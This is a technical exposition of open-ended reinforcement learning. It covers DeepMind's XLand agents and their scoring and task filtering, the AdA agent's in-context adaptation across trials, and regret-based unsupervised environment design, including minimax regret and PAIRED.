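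The symbol ∧ means "and", ∨ means "or" and ¬ means "not". If a true condition counts as 1 and a false one as 0, an option's value is the minimum of its conditions, and the goal's value is the maximum of its options. The reward at each step is therefore 1 if all the conditions in at least one option are true, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the agent stands beside the yellow sphere with nothing in its hands and can see the opponent, who is also empty-handed. The reward is

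$$r = \max\big(\min(0, 1),\ \min(1, 1, 1)\big) = 1.$$

Now the opponent picks up the yellow sphere and stays where it is. The last condition becomes false, and the reward falls to

$$r = \max\big(\min(0, 1),\ \min(1, 1, 0)\big) = 0.$$

The agent can earn reward again by taking the sphere back or by fetching the purple one. It earns reward for every step on which its goal holds, so it can collect at most 900 in an episode.

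Random pairs of goals almost never put two players in complete conflict, so Stooke and colleagues started with a random pair and edited the conditions until the game was about as competitive as they wanted. To measure competitiveness, they listed every combination of true and false conditions, kept those in which at least one player earns reward, and calculated the share in which some player earns nothing. Hide and seek scores 1, and a game in which both players want the same two objects side by side scores 0. If one player wants to hold the yellow sphere and the other wants to stand near the yellow pyramid, three combinations reward at least one player and two of those reward only one, so the game scores 2/3 even though the players have no need to get in each other's way. The measure is based on the logic of the goals and gives little indication of how much the players actually interfere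 with each other.

### How large the task space is

Stooke and colleagues estimated that a 9×9 grid has more than 10¹⁶ possible terrain layouts. They considered every second square in each direction, 25 in all, with each square at one of six heights, which gives 6²⁵, or about 3 × 10¹⁹, arrangements. In a random sample, about 0.07% of arrangements let a player get from any square to any other, which leaves about 2 × 10¹⁶. The estimate covers only the shape of the terrain, so different object positions, sizes and lighting would add many more worlds.

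They estimate about 10³⁷ two-player games when each goal has three options of three conditions. There are about 1.6 million ways to choose three conditions from 212. Making that choice three times gives about 4 × 10¹⁸ goals, and pairing two goals gives about 10³⁷ games. This is only an order-of-magnitude estimate, because the calculation counts the same options in a different order as a new goal and ignores conditions with "not".

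These figures count different reward rules, many of which call for the same skills. Swapping the purple and yellow spheres throughout a game makes a new game that is equally hard. Since the colours of each of three shapes can be rearranged in six ways, a game can have up to 216 such versions. Some combinations of conditions are also impossible to satisfy.

The agents trained on only a tiny part of this space. According to DeepMind's announcement of the work, *Generally capable agents emerge from open-ended play* (2021), each agent in the last generation trained for 200 billion steps on 3.4 million tasks, which combined about 700,000 games with 4,000 worlds. That averages about 65 attempts per task, five tasks per game and 850 tasks per world. Most of the variety therefore came from goals and opponents. There were fewer worlds than the 10,000 levels that agents needed in some Procgen games.

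Stooke and colleagues also argue that the space is smooth, so training can move through it gradually. They prove that a small edit to a goal changes its competitiveness only slightly, as long as the number of combinations that reward nobody stays the same. Their evidence for worlds comes from experiments in which they moved tiles and measured how the routes changed. But smoothness in these measures doesn't guarantee that neighbouring tasks are similar for an agent. Changing a few tiles altered some worlds considerably, and DeepMind describes small changes that pose very different challenges.

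### Scores relative to the best known agents

Returns from different tasks are hard to compare. An agent that has to carry a cube across the world can't get as much reward as one that only has to stay where it starts, even if it plays perfectly. Averaging returns would give the most weight to tasks with high returns and could hide complete failure on a small group of tasks. Stooke and colleagues therefore compared the agent's return with the best return that a set of known agents could achieve with the same goal.

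For a policy π and a goal *g*, let $\text{perf}(\pi, g)$ be the average return over worlds when π faces the most difficult combination of known opponents and opponents' goals. The normalised score is

$$\text{score}(\pi, g) = \frac{\text{perf}(\pi, g)}{\max_{\pi'} \text{perf}(\pi', g)},$$

where π′ ranges over mixtures of the known agents. A mixture picks one agent at random for each episode, with fixed probabilities. The best mixture is the known agents' side of a Nash equilibrium, a situation in which neither side can gain by changing its mixture alone.

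They then sort an agent's scores from lowest to highest and take the percentiles from 0 to 50. A 10th percentile of 60%, for example, means the agent scores at least 60% on nine games in ten. One agent counts as better than another only if it does at least as well on every percentile and better on at least one. Scores above the median don't count, so an agent can't make up for failing most games by excelling at the rest.

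For the final test, the known agents were a fixed set of seven: one that never moves, one that acts at random, and five the team had trained earlier, some on simpler versions of the tasks. A new agent can score more than 100% by beating every mixture of these seven. If perfect play would earn 800 on some task and the best mixture earns 400, an agent that earns 448 scores 112% but gets just over half of the possible return.

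### A network that compares its options

Each agent is a neural network trained with the reinforcement-learning algorithm V-MPO. The image passes through several layers into a recurrent memory, which carries information from one step to the next but doesn't receive the goal. Another part of the network learns to predict which of the goal's conditions currently hold, using the true state as its training target. A goal-attention module then uses the goal to select relevant information from the memory.

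The module does this for the whole goal and also for each option separately, as if that option were the entire goal. In each case it estimates the return the agent can expect. An agent with several options can always ignore all but one, so under the best possible play the whole goal must be worth at least as much as any single option:

$$V^*(g) \ge \max_i V^*(g_i).$$

Suppose the network estimates 40 for a whole goal, 20 for the option involving a cube and 50 for the option involving a sphere. These estimates are inconsistent, because the agent could pursue only the sphere option and expect 50. The module then gives most weight to the information it picked out for the sphere option, and training pulls the estimate for the whole goal up towards 50.

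An agent with this network can switch from one option to another. However, the designers built in the comparison that triggers a switch, and it uses estimates of future reward without working through the steps that would lead to them. Switching options is therefore weak evidence that an agent has learned to plan.

Because the memory doesn't receive the goal, the agent can handle a new goal partway through an episode, which never happened in training. Stooke and colleagues tested this on 500 tasks with one-condition goals, using longer episodes and changing the goal a third of the way through. The agent scored almost the same whether or not they wiped its memory when the goal changed. The old goal therefore didn't hurt its performance, but the time it had already spent in the world didn't seem to help much either.

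### Three tests for a training task

Most tasks drawn at random are too easy or too hard for a given agent to learn from. Before the agent trains on a proposed task, the program has the agent and a policy that acts at random each play it ten times. It accepts the task only if all three conditions below hold. $R_\pi$ is the agent's return, $R_{rand}$ is the random policy's return, and the example settings are illustrations from Stooke and colleagues.

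| Condition | Example setting | Tasks it removes |
|---|---|---|
| $\Pr[R_\pi > m_s] < m_{solved}$ | The agent never scores above 450 | Tasks the agent already does well |
| $\Pr[R_\pi > R_{rand} + m_>] > m_{>cont}$ | The agent beats random play by more than 2 all ten times | Tasks that are too hard for now, or impossible |
| $\mathbb{E}[R_{rand}] < m_{cont}$ | Random play averages less than 5 | Tasks that need little skill |

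With these settings, a task would pass if the agent scored between 30 and 200 and random play scored nothing. A task that rewards staying at the starting point would fail, because random play earns too much. The procedure removes impossible tasks without anyone identifying them, since no agent can reliably beat random play when there is no reward to earn. But it also holds back difficult tasks on which the agent can't yet score, until skills from other tasks allow it to earn some reward. Methods that select tasks by regret instead compare the agent's return with the best achievable return.

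The mix of accepted tasks changed as the agents improved, although nobody scheduled the changes. From the third generation onwards, agents trained against stronger opponents, in more competitive games, with fewer options to choose from, and more conditions had to change before they could earn any reward.

### Populations and generations

The best thresholds for these tests may change during training, since a setting that helps a beginner can leave a stronger agent with nothing to learn. Stooke and colleagues therefore used population-based training, running several agents in parallel, each with its own thresholds and learning rate. Every 100 million steps, the program looks for an agent that does at least as well as another at the 10th, 20th and 50th percentiles and is more than 1% better on the three combined. It replaces the weaker agent with a copy of the stronger one, including its weights,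 settings and current training tasks, then randomly changes some of the copied settings.

These comparisons use a separate set of validation tasks that the agents don't train on. The same procedure generates these tasks and the final test tasks, so the process selects agents and thresholds that suit tasks of that kind. The final scores are good evidence about new tasks from this generator, but weaker evidence about tasks designed in other ways.

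The team trained five such populations in sequence and called each one a generation. From the second generation on, every agent spent its first 4 billion steps learning partly from the best agent of the previous generation through distillation, which penalized it for choosing actions with different probabilities from that teacher. The penalty applied only after steps without reward, so the new agent learned from its teacher how to find reward but could find better ways of keeping it.

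The best agent of each generation also became an opponent for later agents and joined the known agents used to set the standard on validation tasks. That standard was based at first on only the motionless and random agents, and it rose with each generation. The seven agents used for the final test stayed the same.

### Rewarding an agent for undoing its own changes

Early in training, an agent rarely earns any reward, and the ordinary reward can discourage it from exploring. If the agent happens to satisfy its goal, moving things around may cost it reward that it can't see. In the first two generations, Stooke and colleagues therefore used a different reward, which they call self reward-play:

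$$r^{srp}_t = |r_t - r_{t-1}|$$

The agent earns 1 whenever its ordinary reward changes in either direction. If its goal is to have a purple cube on the white floor, it earns a point for putting the cube there, another for taking it off and a third for putting it back, but nothing while the cube stays where it is. Training also sets the discount factor to zero at each change, so the agent learns to cause the next change as quickly as possible and ignore rewards after that.

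This teaches an agent to find and handle the relevant objects, but not to keep its goal satisfied. Agents in the first two generations were judged by participation, the percentage of validation tasks in which they earned any ordinary reward. The third to fifth generations used the ordinary reward and the normalised percentiles.

### Results on held-out tasks

The final test set had 1,678 pairings of a game with a world. The agent played each pairing with all seven known agents, which makes 11,746 tasks. These are the scores of the best agents after the second and fifth generations:

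| Generation | Participation | 10th percentile | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second | 91% | 23% | 79% |
| Fifth | 95% | 82% | 112% |

Participation requires only one rewarded step out of 900, and it hardly changed between the two generations. The 10th percentile rose much more, so the later training mainly improved how well the agent did on tasks where it could already earn something. The median of 112% means that in half of the games the agent did at least 12% better than the best mixture of the seven known agents. How close it came to perfect play is unknown.

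The agent also scored especially well, relative to the known agents, in competitive games and in games with many conditions. The known agents may have been worse at these games than at others, which would raise the agent's normalised score even if its own play were mediocre.

While generating training tasks, the program rejected any world or game that matched one in the validation or test sets, including games that matched after recolouring. It allowed similar games. If a test game required the agent to hold a purple sphere near a yellow cube, for instance, the agent could have met each of those conditions many times in other combinations. The scores therefore show that the agent can handle new combinations of familiar conditions in new worlds, but not how it would handle a relation it had never met, such as one object being heavier than another.

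Stooke and colleagues examined the few percent of test tasks in which none of their agents had earned reward. Some required the agent to put another player on a particular floor, either directly or through a combination of two conditions. Others required it to make another player hold something, which it can't do unless that player cooperates. In one task, a rare fault in the physics simulation had put the object out of reach. The researchers judge that a human couldn't have solved any of these tasks, and excluding them raises participation to 100%. Their explanations are plausible, but they came up with them after seeing where the agents had failed.

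They also wrote 42 tasks by hand, including hide and seek and capture the flag, and excluded them from training. The agent earned some reward in 36 of them, and its failures included tasks that required building a way up or leading another player somewhere. Its average return was 585. Since no policy can earn more than 900, that is at least 65% of the return from perfect play. This percentage is a more direct measure of skill than the median of 112%, but it covers only 42 tasks, one of which rewards the agent for staying where it starts.

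### The contribution of each part of training

To find out which parts of this process mattered, Stooke and colleagues removed some of them and trained new agents. In a set-up like the first generation, the full method reached 84% participation after 16 billion steps. Removing the task filter, the zero discount or self reward-play significantly reduced participation. With all three removed, the agent learned nothing useful.

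They then compared 10th-percentile scores in a set-up like the third generation's, in which agents first learned from a teacher and trained for 20 billion steps. Replacing population-based training with eight agents on fixed settings lowered the best agent's score by about 20%. Also replacing the goal-attention module with a simpler network lowered it by about another 30%. Removing only the task filter lowered it by about 65%, the largest loss.

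Procgen agents could learn from levels drawn at random, but XLand agents needed more than random tasks, even when they began with a teacher. A large task space helped only when the training process kept finding tasks at the right difficulty. The comparison doesn't show which of the three tests mattered most, and because it uses the 10th percentile, it measures the drop in performance on the agent's weakest games rather than the drop in its average.

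To test whether starting a new generation helped, the team also kept training the fourth generation. The fifth overtook it, even when both had trained for the same total time.

### Fine-tuning on a single task

Stooke and colleagues also tested whether broad training gives an agent a head start when it has to learn one particular task. They took the final agent and trained it further on each of several hand-written tasks for 100 million steps, or about 30 minutes. They used neither the task filter nor population-based training and did not adjust any settings. For comparison, they trained new agents from scratch on the same tasks for the same number of steps. These are the average returns as a percentage of 900:

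| Agent | Percentage of the upper bound |
|---|---|
| Trained from scratch | 9% |
| Final agent, no further training | 39% |
| Final agent, fine-tuned | 77% |

Even a perfect player needs time to reach the objects, so the upper bound is loose and each agent was closer to the best possible return than its percentage suggests. The 39% is well below the agent's 65% average over all 42 hand-written tasks, so the tasks chosen for fine-tuning must have been harder than most. Stooke and colleagues report an average improvement of 340%, although the average return only doubled. The 340% is presumably an average of the improvements on individual tasks, which gives great weight to tasks that began with very low returns.

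In most of these tasks, the agents trained from scratch never earned any reward. Fine-tuning taught the final agent to lead another player to a target floor, a task in which it had previously earned nothing. The broad training clearly made new tasks much quicker to learn, but it didn't reduce the total amount of training, since it had already taken about 2,000 times as many steps as the fine-tuning. The agents trained from scratch also had no help with exploration, and the earlier experiments had failed without that help too.

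Fine-tuning still needs 100 million steps of practice and changes the network's weights. In *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023), DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team used a larger version of XLand to train AdA, an agent that improves over a few attempts without changing its weights.

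## AdA: learning an unseen task within one episode

AdA gets at most a few thousand time steps with a new task and has to store whatever it finds out in its memory. Its training therefore has to teach it what information to look for and how to use it.

### How a network with fixed weights keeps learning

In *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, a trial is one attempt at a task and an episode is a series of trials at the same task. After each trial the task returns to its starting state, but the agent keeps its memory until the episode ends.

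Two groups introduced this set-up at about the same time: Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016), in *RL²*, where "trial" and "episode" have the opposite meanings, and Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to reinforcement learn*. Both trained a network with memory on many tasks and let it observe its own rewards. Training then adjusts the weights θ to raise the expected return over the whole episode, not over a single trial:

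$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{m,k}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{kT-1} \gamma^t r_t\right]$$

Here *m* is the task, *k* is the number of trials and *T* is the number of time steps in each trial. Because the sum runs across trials, an action in the first trial can be worth taking solely for what the agent learns from it.

One of AdA's test tasks, Two Doors, shows why this teaches an agent to remember. The object the agent needs is behind one of two large blocks at opposite ends of the world, and each trial is long enough to reach only one of them. Suppose the object is equally likely to be behind either block and stays there for all six trials. An agent without memory finds it in three trials on average, whether it always goes left or chooses at random. An agent with memory has a 50% chance of finding it in the first trial and then finds it in all five later ones, for an average of 5.5. Training therefore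 favours weights that make the agent remember what was behind the first block and use that in later trials.

The result is two nested learning processes. *Causal Reasoning from Meta-reinforcement Learning* (2019) calls the slow adjustment of the weights the outer loop. The inner loop runs in the network's activations and continues after the weights are frozen. Researchers call this training meta-reinforcement learning, because the agent learns how to learn. AdA uses a "black box" method, which leaves the inner loop entirely to the network. *A Tutorial on Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2023) distinguishes such methods from those that build in a learning rule and those that explicitly infer which task the agent faces.

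The learned procedures can work very well on small problems. Duan and colleagues tested theirs on slot machines with unknown odds. With five machines and ten pulls, the network won 6.7 times on average, against 6.6 for a strategy based on the Gittins index, a calculation that is optimal when play goes on indefinitely. With 50 machines and 500 pulls, the network won 439 times, against 464 for the Gittins strategy. The same network matched the Gittins strategy when trained to imitate its choices, so the shortfall came from the outer loop, not the network's capacity.

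In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) compared such networks with a Bayes-optimal agent, which starts with the correct probability of every possible task, updates these probabilities after each observation and then acts to get the highest expected return. On 14 small prediction and slot-machine tasks, the trained networks behaved almost exactly like this ideal agent. The researchers could also translate the networks' memory states into the ideal agent's records, and back, with little loss. They chose tasks whose optimal solution they could calculate. Nobody can calculate the optimal solution for XLand, so how close AdA comes to it is unknown.

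### Rules that the agent has to discover

The tasks in the original XLand differed in their worlds, goals and players, but objects always behaved in the same way. XLand 2.0 adds production rules, which change what happens when objects meet. Each rule has a condition and a list of new objects, for example:

$$\text{near}(\text{yellow sphere, black cube}) \rightarrow \text{purple cube, black cube}$$

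When the sphere comes within a metre of the cube, both disappear and the two objects on the right appear. If the list is empty, the rule simply destroys the objects in its condition. A task can have several rules, and the generator can hide parts of them from the agent in three ways:

| What the generator hides | What the agent sees of the example |
|---|---|
| The whole rule | Only that a rule exists |
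| One object, wherever it occurs in the rules | near(hidden object 1, black cube) → purple cube, black cube |
| The relation in the condition | hidden relation 1(yellow sphere, black cube) → purple cube, black cube |

Goals are simpler than before, to make up for the extra complexity. Each is a single relation between two things, such as the player holding a black cube, or the negation of such a relation.

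To build a single-player task, the generator draws a goal and adds a chain of one to four rules that the player must trigger in sequence to obtain the objects in the goal. It places the ingredients for the first rule in the world, along with up to ten objects that the chain doesn't need. Finally, it adds dead-end rules, which produce only useless objects and may use up an essential ingredient. An agent that triggers every rule it can find will therefore often make its task impossible until the next trial.

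A trial lasts 10 to 40 seconds, or 75 to 300 time steps for the agent. The rules can generate more than 10⁴⁰ tasks, and the Adaptive Agents Team combined 50,000 worlds with 500,000 games in advance to create a pool of 25 billion of them.

### From exploration to refinement in one task

The team also wrote probe tasks by hand, each designed to reveal a particular ability. In Wrong Pair Disappears, the player has to hold a black cube, but the world doesn't contain one. The task has two fully hidden rules. One turns the right pair of objects into a black cube, and the other destroys objects the player needs. The world also has drops the player can't climb back up, and it is hard to see far.

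With one or two trials, AdA brings different objects together until it either makes the cube or reaches the dead end. A dead end ruins that trial, but the agent learns which pair to avoid, and the next trial starts with all the objects back in place. Once AdA finds the right pair, it goes straight for those objects in later trials and takes shorter routes. By the eighth trial, it earns almost as much reward as a copy fine-tuned on the probe tasks.

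The team calls this behaviour "hypothesis-driven exploration". The label describes how the agent's paths look from above, not whether the agent represents hypotheses or plans its experiments. One result suggests that its exploration is less deliberate than the label implies. AdA can observe how many trials remain, so it could take more risks in the first of eight trials than in a single trial. Yet its first-trial scores are almost identical either way. The team points out that this may be the best strategy for these tasks, since an agent that doesn't know the rules has to experiment to earn anything. But training may also have discouraged patience, because it counts the reward from every trial and discounts later rewards.

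### What the agent remembers and how it chooses actions

At each time step, AdA receives a small first-person image, its goal, the visible parts of the rules, its previous action and reward, and the time and trials remaining. A network turns these into a list of numbers and passes the list to a Transformer-XL, a transformer that stores activations from earlier steps and can draw on any of them directly. AdA stores 300 steps in each of six layers. Since the activations in one layer already contain information from further back, the memory can in principle reach 1,800 steps into the past, enough for six of the longest trials.

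AdA is trained with the Muesli algorithm (Hessel, Danihelka and colleagues, 2021). It learns a model that uses the memory's output to predict rewards, future returns and AdA's own action probabilities up to four steps ahead. MuZero, an earlier DeepMind system for board games and Atari, uses such a model to search for a good sequence of actions before every move.

Muesli does not. When the agent acts, it samples an action directly from the policy network without consulting the model's forecasts. The model has two uses, both in training. Learning to make the predictions improves the internal representations that the policy shares. The model also estimates how good each action would have been, by looking one step ahead:

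$$\hat{q}(s,a) = \hat{r}_1(s,a) + \gamma\,\hat{v}_1(s,a)$$

Here $\hat{r}_1$ is the predicted reward for taking action *a* in state *s*, and $\hat{v}_1$ is the predicted return from then on. Suppose γ is 0.9. If going left is predicted to bring no reward now and 10 later, its estimate is 9. If going right is predicted to bring 1 now and 5 later, its estimate is 5.5. Training then makes the policy more likely to go left in similar situations.

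Muesli reached a median score of 1,041% of human performance in Atari games without search, nearly matching the 1,047% that MuZero reached with it. Muesli did worse when Hessel and colleagues trained its model to predict only one step ahead, even though the estimate above uses only one step. The longer predictions must therefore help mainly by improving the representations. In Go on a small board, a version with search still played better, and adding search to a trained Muesli agent closed part of the gap.

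AdA has no built-in procedure for planning with this part of the system as it plays. If it plans, it does so through computations that its network learned. Hoppmann and Scholz (2026), in *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, describe this part as "a dynamics model for planning", which could suggest that AdA does plan with it during play.

### The main run

The main single-player agent has 353 million weights and trained for 100 billion steps, on episodes of one to six trials. For the first 4 billion steps it also learned from a smaller teacher, which had trained for 25 billion steps. The whole process took about five weeks on 64 of Google's TPU chips, and AdA was still improving when it ended. A trial takes at least 75 steps, so 100 billion steps allow at most 1.3 billion trials. AdA can therefore have trained on at most about 5% of the 25 billion tasks in its pool.

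The team tested AdA on 1,000 new tasks from the same generator, none of which used a game or a terrain from training. The score is AdA's reward in the last trial of an episode, divided by the highest last-trial reward earned by a copy of AdA fine-tuned on the test tasks. To measure adaptation, the team ran separate episodes of 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and 13 trials and compared their last trials.

AdA's score rose with more trials on over 80% of the test tasks. The largest gain came between one trial and two, but AdA was still improving at 8 and 13 trials, even though it had never trained on more than six. Thirteen trials last at most 3,900 time steps. In its first trial, AdA did as well as an agent trained only on single trials, so learning to adapt did not worsen its first attempt at unfamiliar tasks.

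The scores are relative to what the same agent can achieve with further training. A score near 1 therefore means that a few trials gave AdA most of the benefit of fine-tuning, but AdA can still play a task badly at that score if the fine-tuned copy does too. Like the original XLand agent, AdA was tested only on tasks from a single generator. Adapting across different simulators has been harder. According to *Vintix II* (2026), an earlier agent trained on data from several domains adapted well on its training tasks but only to a limited extent on unseen ones. *Vintix II* changes the training method and reports adaptation to unseen tasks as well.

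The team trained a second, larger agent on a mixture of single-player and cooperative two-player tasks. It improved with more trials on almost 90% of new two-player tasks. In Pass Over the Wall Repeatedly, for instance, the players can't see each other and have to pass three objects across an opaque wall in the right order. Two copies of the agent gradually found a way to do this, then got faster.

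On 216 tasks that a single player could solve, two copies of the agent also did much better than one copy with a partner that acted at random. This suggests the copies divided the work, though a random partner may also get in the way. An agent also has an easier time playing with a copy of itself than with an unfamiliar partner. In *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (2026), meta-trained agents did not improve over time with unfamiliar teammates, even when they could observe exactly what those teammates did.

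### The comparison with people

For a human benchmark, the Adaptive Agents Team had 100 people play 30 single-player probe tasks. They first practised on 23 other tasks to learn the controls and how XLand works. Since people remember earlier episodes, each person played each probe task only once, with 1, 2, 3, 5 or 8 trials. This gave about 19 results for each combination of task and number of trials.

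Both AdA and the human players improved with more trials. AdA's median score rose at least as steeply as the players', especially over the first few trials. The players reported lag, which may have lowered their scores, so the team also divided each group's results by that group's own best score. These adjusted scores can be used to compare how quickly the two groups improved, but not how well they played.

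People and AdA performed very differently on a few tasks. In Spacer Tool, the player has to bring two objects together, but touching either one destroys it, so the solution is to push them with a third object. People solved this task but AdA didn't, and the team notes that such situations are extremely rare in XLand. AdA solved a task that people couldn't, which required combining eight objects on top of a high plateau without knocking any off. All the rules in that task were visible, so people probably struggled with control.

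"Human-timescale" in the paper's title refers to the time spent on a new task, not to prior experience. AdA trained for 100 billion steps, which correspond to more than 400 years of continuous play. The human players had a lifetime of experience with physical objects but had practiced on only 23 tasks in XLand.

The comparison is also weakened because the team used scores on the hand-written probe tasks to choose the training settings for its best agent. AdA never trained on these tasks, but the choice favoured settings that happened to suit them. The 1,000 generated test tasks are therefore better evidence that AdA adapts, though the probe tasks make it easier to see how it does so.

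### Memory, curriculum and a teacher

To find out what adaptation depended on, the team changed one component at a time in agents that were smaller or trained for less time. They first compared three types of memory in networks of equal size. An ordinary recurrent network, which must compress everything it remembers into one state, hardly adapted at all. The Transformer-XL adapted best. Letting the recurrent network look back at 64 stored activations recovered most of the difference, so adaptation depends on direct access to past steps rather than on the transformer itself. Duan and colleagues had used an ordinary recurrent network successfully, but their tasks required remembering much less detail.

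Agents trained on tasks drawn uniformly from the pool did much worse than agents trained with a curriculum, both on the first trial and after several. One curriculum was a version of XLand's task filter that compares the agent with a policy that does nothing. The other, prioritised level replay, keeps returning to tasks where the agent seems to have the most left to learn. It gave the best results, particularly when the agent had many trials.

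The teacher mattered most for large networks. After 22 billion steps without one, a network with 533 million weights did worse than one with 76 million. When both learned from a 76-million-weight teacher for the first 4 billion steps, the larger network was clearly better. Part of this benefit could come from the teacher's own training, but in another experiment, a student overtook a teacher of the same size even when the team counted the teacher's steps as part of the student's training. The team suspects that networks form bad representations early in training and that a new network with a teacher can avoid them. A third generation improved further, but by less.

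The team trained each version of the agent in these comparisons only once, from one random seed. To justify this, it trained the 76-million-weight agent from five seeds and found that the median score had a standard deviation of at most 0.04, much smaller than the differences in the comparisons. But the team checked only one size of network in one set-up, and training might be less stable in others. The failure of the 533-million-weight network without a teacher is the result that most needs repeating, because large transformers are notoriously hard to train with reinforcement learning.

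### Why adaptation stopped after 13 trials

Agents trained on at most six trials stopped improving after about 13 trials. This was probably because they had never been rewarded for behaviour whose benefits came after the sixth trial, and because their memory reached back only 1,800 steps. The team tested both explanations by raising the maximum number of training trials from 6 to 24 and extending the memory to 7,200 steps. To lengthen the memory without more computation, they used a small recurrent network to summarise recent events at each step and stored only every fourth summary.

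Extending the memory alone made no difference, because the agent had never learned to use the extra capacity. Training on up to 24 trials helped even with the old memory. Doing both helped most, and the agents then kept improving in episodes longer than half an hour. The main limit was therefore a lack of practice with long episodes. The benefit of the longer memory also shows that the agents used what they had learned many trials earlier, rather than only adjusting what they did in the previous one.

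Storing a growing history takes more and more memory, so recent work tries to compress it. *Scalable In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Recurrent Algorithm Distillation* (2026) repeatedly condenses old experience into a fixed-size memory, and generally matches or beats a standard method that needs much longer inputs. *Remember Less, Adapt Longer* (2026) compares several kinds of limited memory. In a task where the agent must find a key and then a door, success at the door rises from about 15% on the first attempt to over 80% on the ninth. The version without long-term memory stays near its first-attempt rate, which is direct evidence that the improvement comes from remembering the layout.

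### Learning from a demonstration

Since AdA learns from whatever is in its memory, the Adaptive Agents Team tried giving it another agent's experience. In the first trial, a fine-tuned copy of AdA controlled the player while AdA received the observations as usual. AdA, which had never trained with demonstrations, then took over for the remaining trials.

On the 30 single-player probe tasks, AdA's median score was higher with a demonstration than without one, however many trials it had. But it was lower than the demonstrator's, so AdA could use only part of what it had seen. Demonstrations helped most with short routes and with solutions that needed one or two rules. When a solution needed three or more rules, AdA tended to remember some of them and go back to experimenting for the rest.

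Demonstrations of long routes didn't help either. The team thinks they were too long for AdA's memory. Each layer stores exactly 300 steps, the length of the longest trials, so AdA soon loses direct access to the start of such a demonstration in the second trial. It could then recover the start only from traces left in later activations.

A demonstration can also correct a habit. In one probe task, the player sees a yellow cube from the starting point but must choose between two paths once the cube is out of sight. AdA tended to take the left-hand path, which leads to a black cube, perhaps because training had given it a preference for black cubes or for going left. After watching a person take the right-hand path, it went to the yellow cube in the next trial.

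The team showed AdA human demonstrations of six tasks. In two, AdA came close to the best possible result and outperformed the human demonstrator. In three others, including Spacer Tool, it still failed. AdA had seen a complete solution in Spacer Tool, so exploration was no longer the obstacle. The team thinks using one object to push another was too unlike anything in its training.

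## Choosing training environments by regret

Prioritised level replay, the curriculum that worked best for AdA, chooses an agent's training environments by estimating the agent's regret, as do several other methods. Regret is the best achievable return in an environment minus the return the agent gets. An agent with high regret in a maze is failing where success is possible, so it may have something to learn there.

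Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) named the general problem "unsupervised environment design" in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*. A researcher supplies an environment with free parameters, such as the positions of the walls and the goal in a maze, and an algorithm sets those parameters during training without any information about the test mazes.

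### Random mazes and impossible mazes

The simplest way to choose training levels is domain randomisation, which draws every parameter at random. But Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel (2020) point out in *Prioritized Level Replay* that what an agent can learn from a level depends on what it can already do. Domain randomisation doesn't adjust for this, so agents waste time in levels where they never reach a reward and in levels they have already mastered.

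Generating environments at random also rarely produces structure. Blocks scattered over an open grid usually leave short paths around them, so the agent gets little practice with long corridors and dead ends. Dennis and colleagues trained agents on such grids and then tested them in two difficult hand-designed mazes, where the agents never reached the goal.

Another approach is to train a second network, the adversary, to build environments in which the agent does as badly as possible. The agent does worst when it can't reach the goal, so the adversary learns to wall off the goal. A similar problem occurred with a simulated one-legged robot, where the adversary could apply extra forces to the joints. The researchers limited these forces to a tenth of the robot's own strength at first and raised the limit to its full strength over 300 rounds of training. After that, the adversary made the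 task unsolvable, and the robot received no reward for the rest of training.

### Minimax regret in three mazes

Let $U_\theta(\pi)$ be the expected return of policy π in the environment with parameters θ, and let $\pi^*_\theta$ be the best policy for that environment. The regret of π is

$$\mathrm{Regret}_\theta(\pi) = U_\theta(\pi^*_\theta) - U_\theta(\pi),$$

and a minimax regret policy is one whose largest regret, over all environments, is as small as possible:

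$$\pi_{MMR} \in \arg\min_\pi \max_\theta \mathrm{Regret}_\theta(\pi).$$

Suppose there are three mazes, and an agent gets more reward for reaching the goal sooner. Agent A heads straight for the goal and gets stuck easily, while agent B explores more carefully. The numbers are invented.

| | Easy maze | Hard maze | Unsolvable maze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best possible return | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Agent A's return | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0 |
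| Agent A's regret | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Agent B's return | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Agent B's regret | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0 |

If a random generator produces the easy maze 80% of the time and the hard and unsolvable mazes 10% each, agent A spends most of its training in a maze it has nearly mastered. An adversary that minimises return always picks the unsolvable maze, where neither agent can learn anything. Choosing by regret gives agent A the hard maze and agent B the easy one, where B still wastes steps. As an agent improves in one maze, its regret there falls until another maze has higher regret and is chosen instead, so a curriculum forms without anyone ranking the mazes by difficulty.

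The three rules also rank the agents differently. Agent A has the higher average return under the random generator, 0.69 against 0.61. The agents tie under the worst-case rule, because both score 0 in the unsolvable maze. Agent B ranks higher under minimax regret, because its largest regret is 0.20, against 0.50 for agent A. Choosing by minimax regret here therefore means accepting a lower average return to avoid large failures. Dennis and colleagues trace all three rules to older work on decisions when the probabilities are unknown: averaging over equally likely cases to Laplace, the worst-case rule to Wald, and minimax regret to Savage.

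They also prove that a minimax regret policy succeeds in every environment where success is possible, provided that some single policy can do so and that the gap in reward between success and failure is larger than the differences among successes or among failures. Suppose failure in a maze earns 0 and success earns between 0.6 and 0.9. Failing in a solvable maze then gives a regret of at least 0.6, while succeeding slowly gives a regret of at most 0.3. A policy that succeeds in every solvable maze therefore has a lower maximum regret than any policy that is certain to fail in at least one of them.

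### PAIRED: estimating regret with a second agent

Nobody knows the best possible return in a freshly generated maze. Dennis and colleagues estimate it with a second agent. Their method, PAIRED, trains three networks together: the protagonist, which is the agent they want to use afterwards, an antagonist that plays the same mazes, and an adversary that builds them. Each round of training has four steps:

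1. The adversary places the agent's starting point, then the goal, then the blocks one at a time. It sees the whole maze as it builds.
2. The protagonist and the antagonist each play the finished maze several times.
3. The program estimates regret as the antagonist's best return minus the protagonist's average return.
4. The adversary and the antagonist receive this estimate as their reward, and the protagonist receives its negative.

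With $\tau^A$ and $\tau^P$ for the attempts of the antagonist and the protagonist, the estimate is

$$\mathrm{Regret} \approx \max_{\tau^A} U_\theta(\tau^A) - \mathbb{E}_{\tau^P}\left[U_\theta(\tau^P)\right].$$

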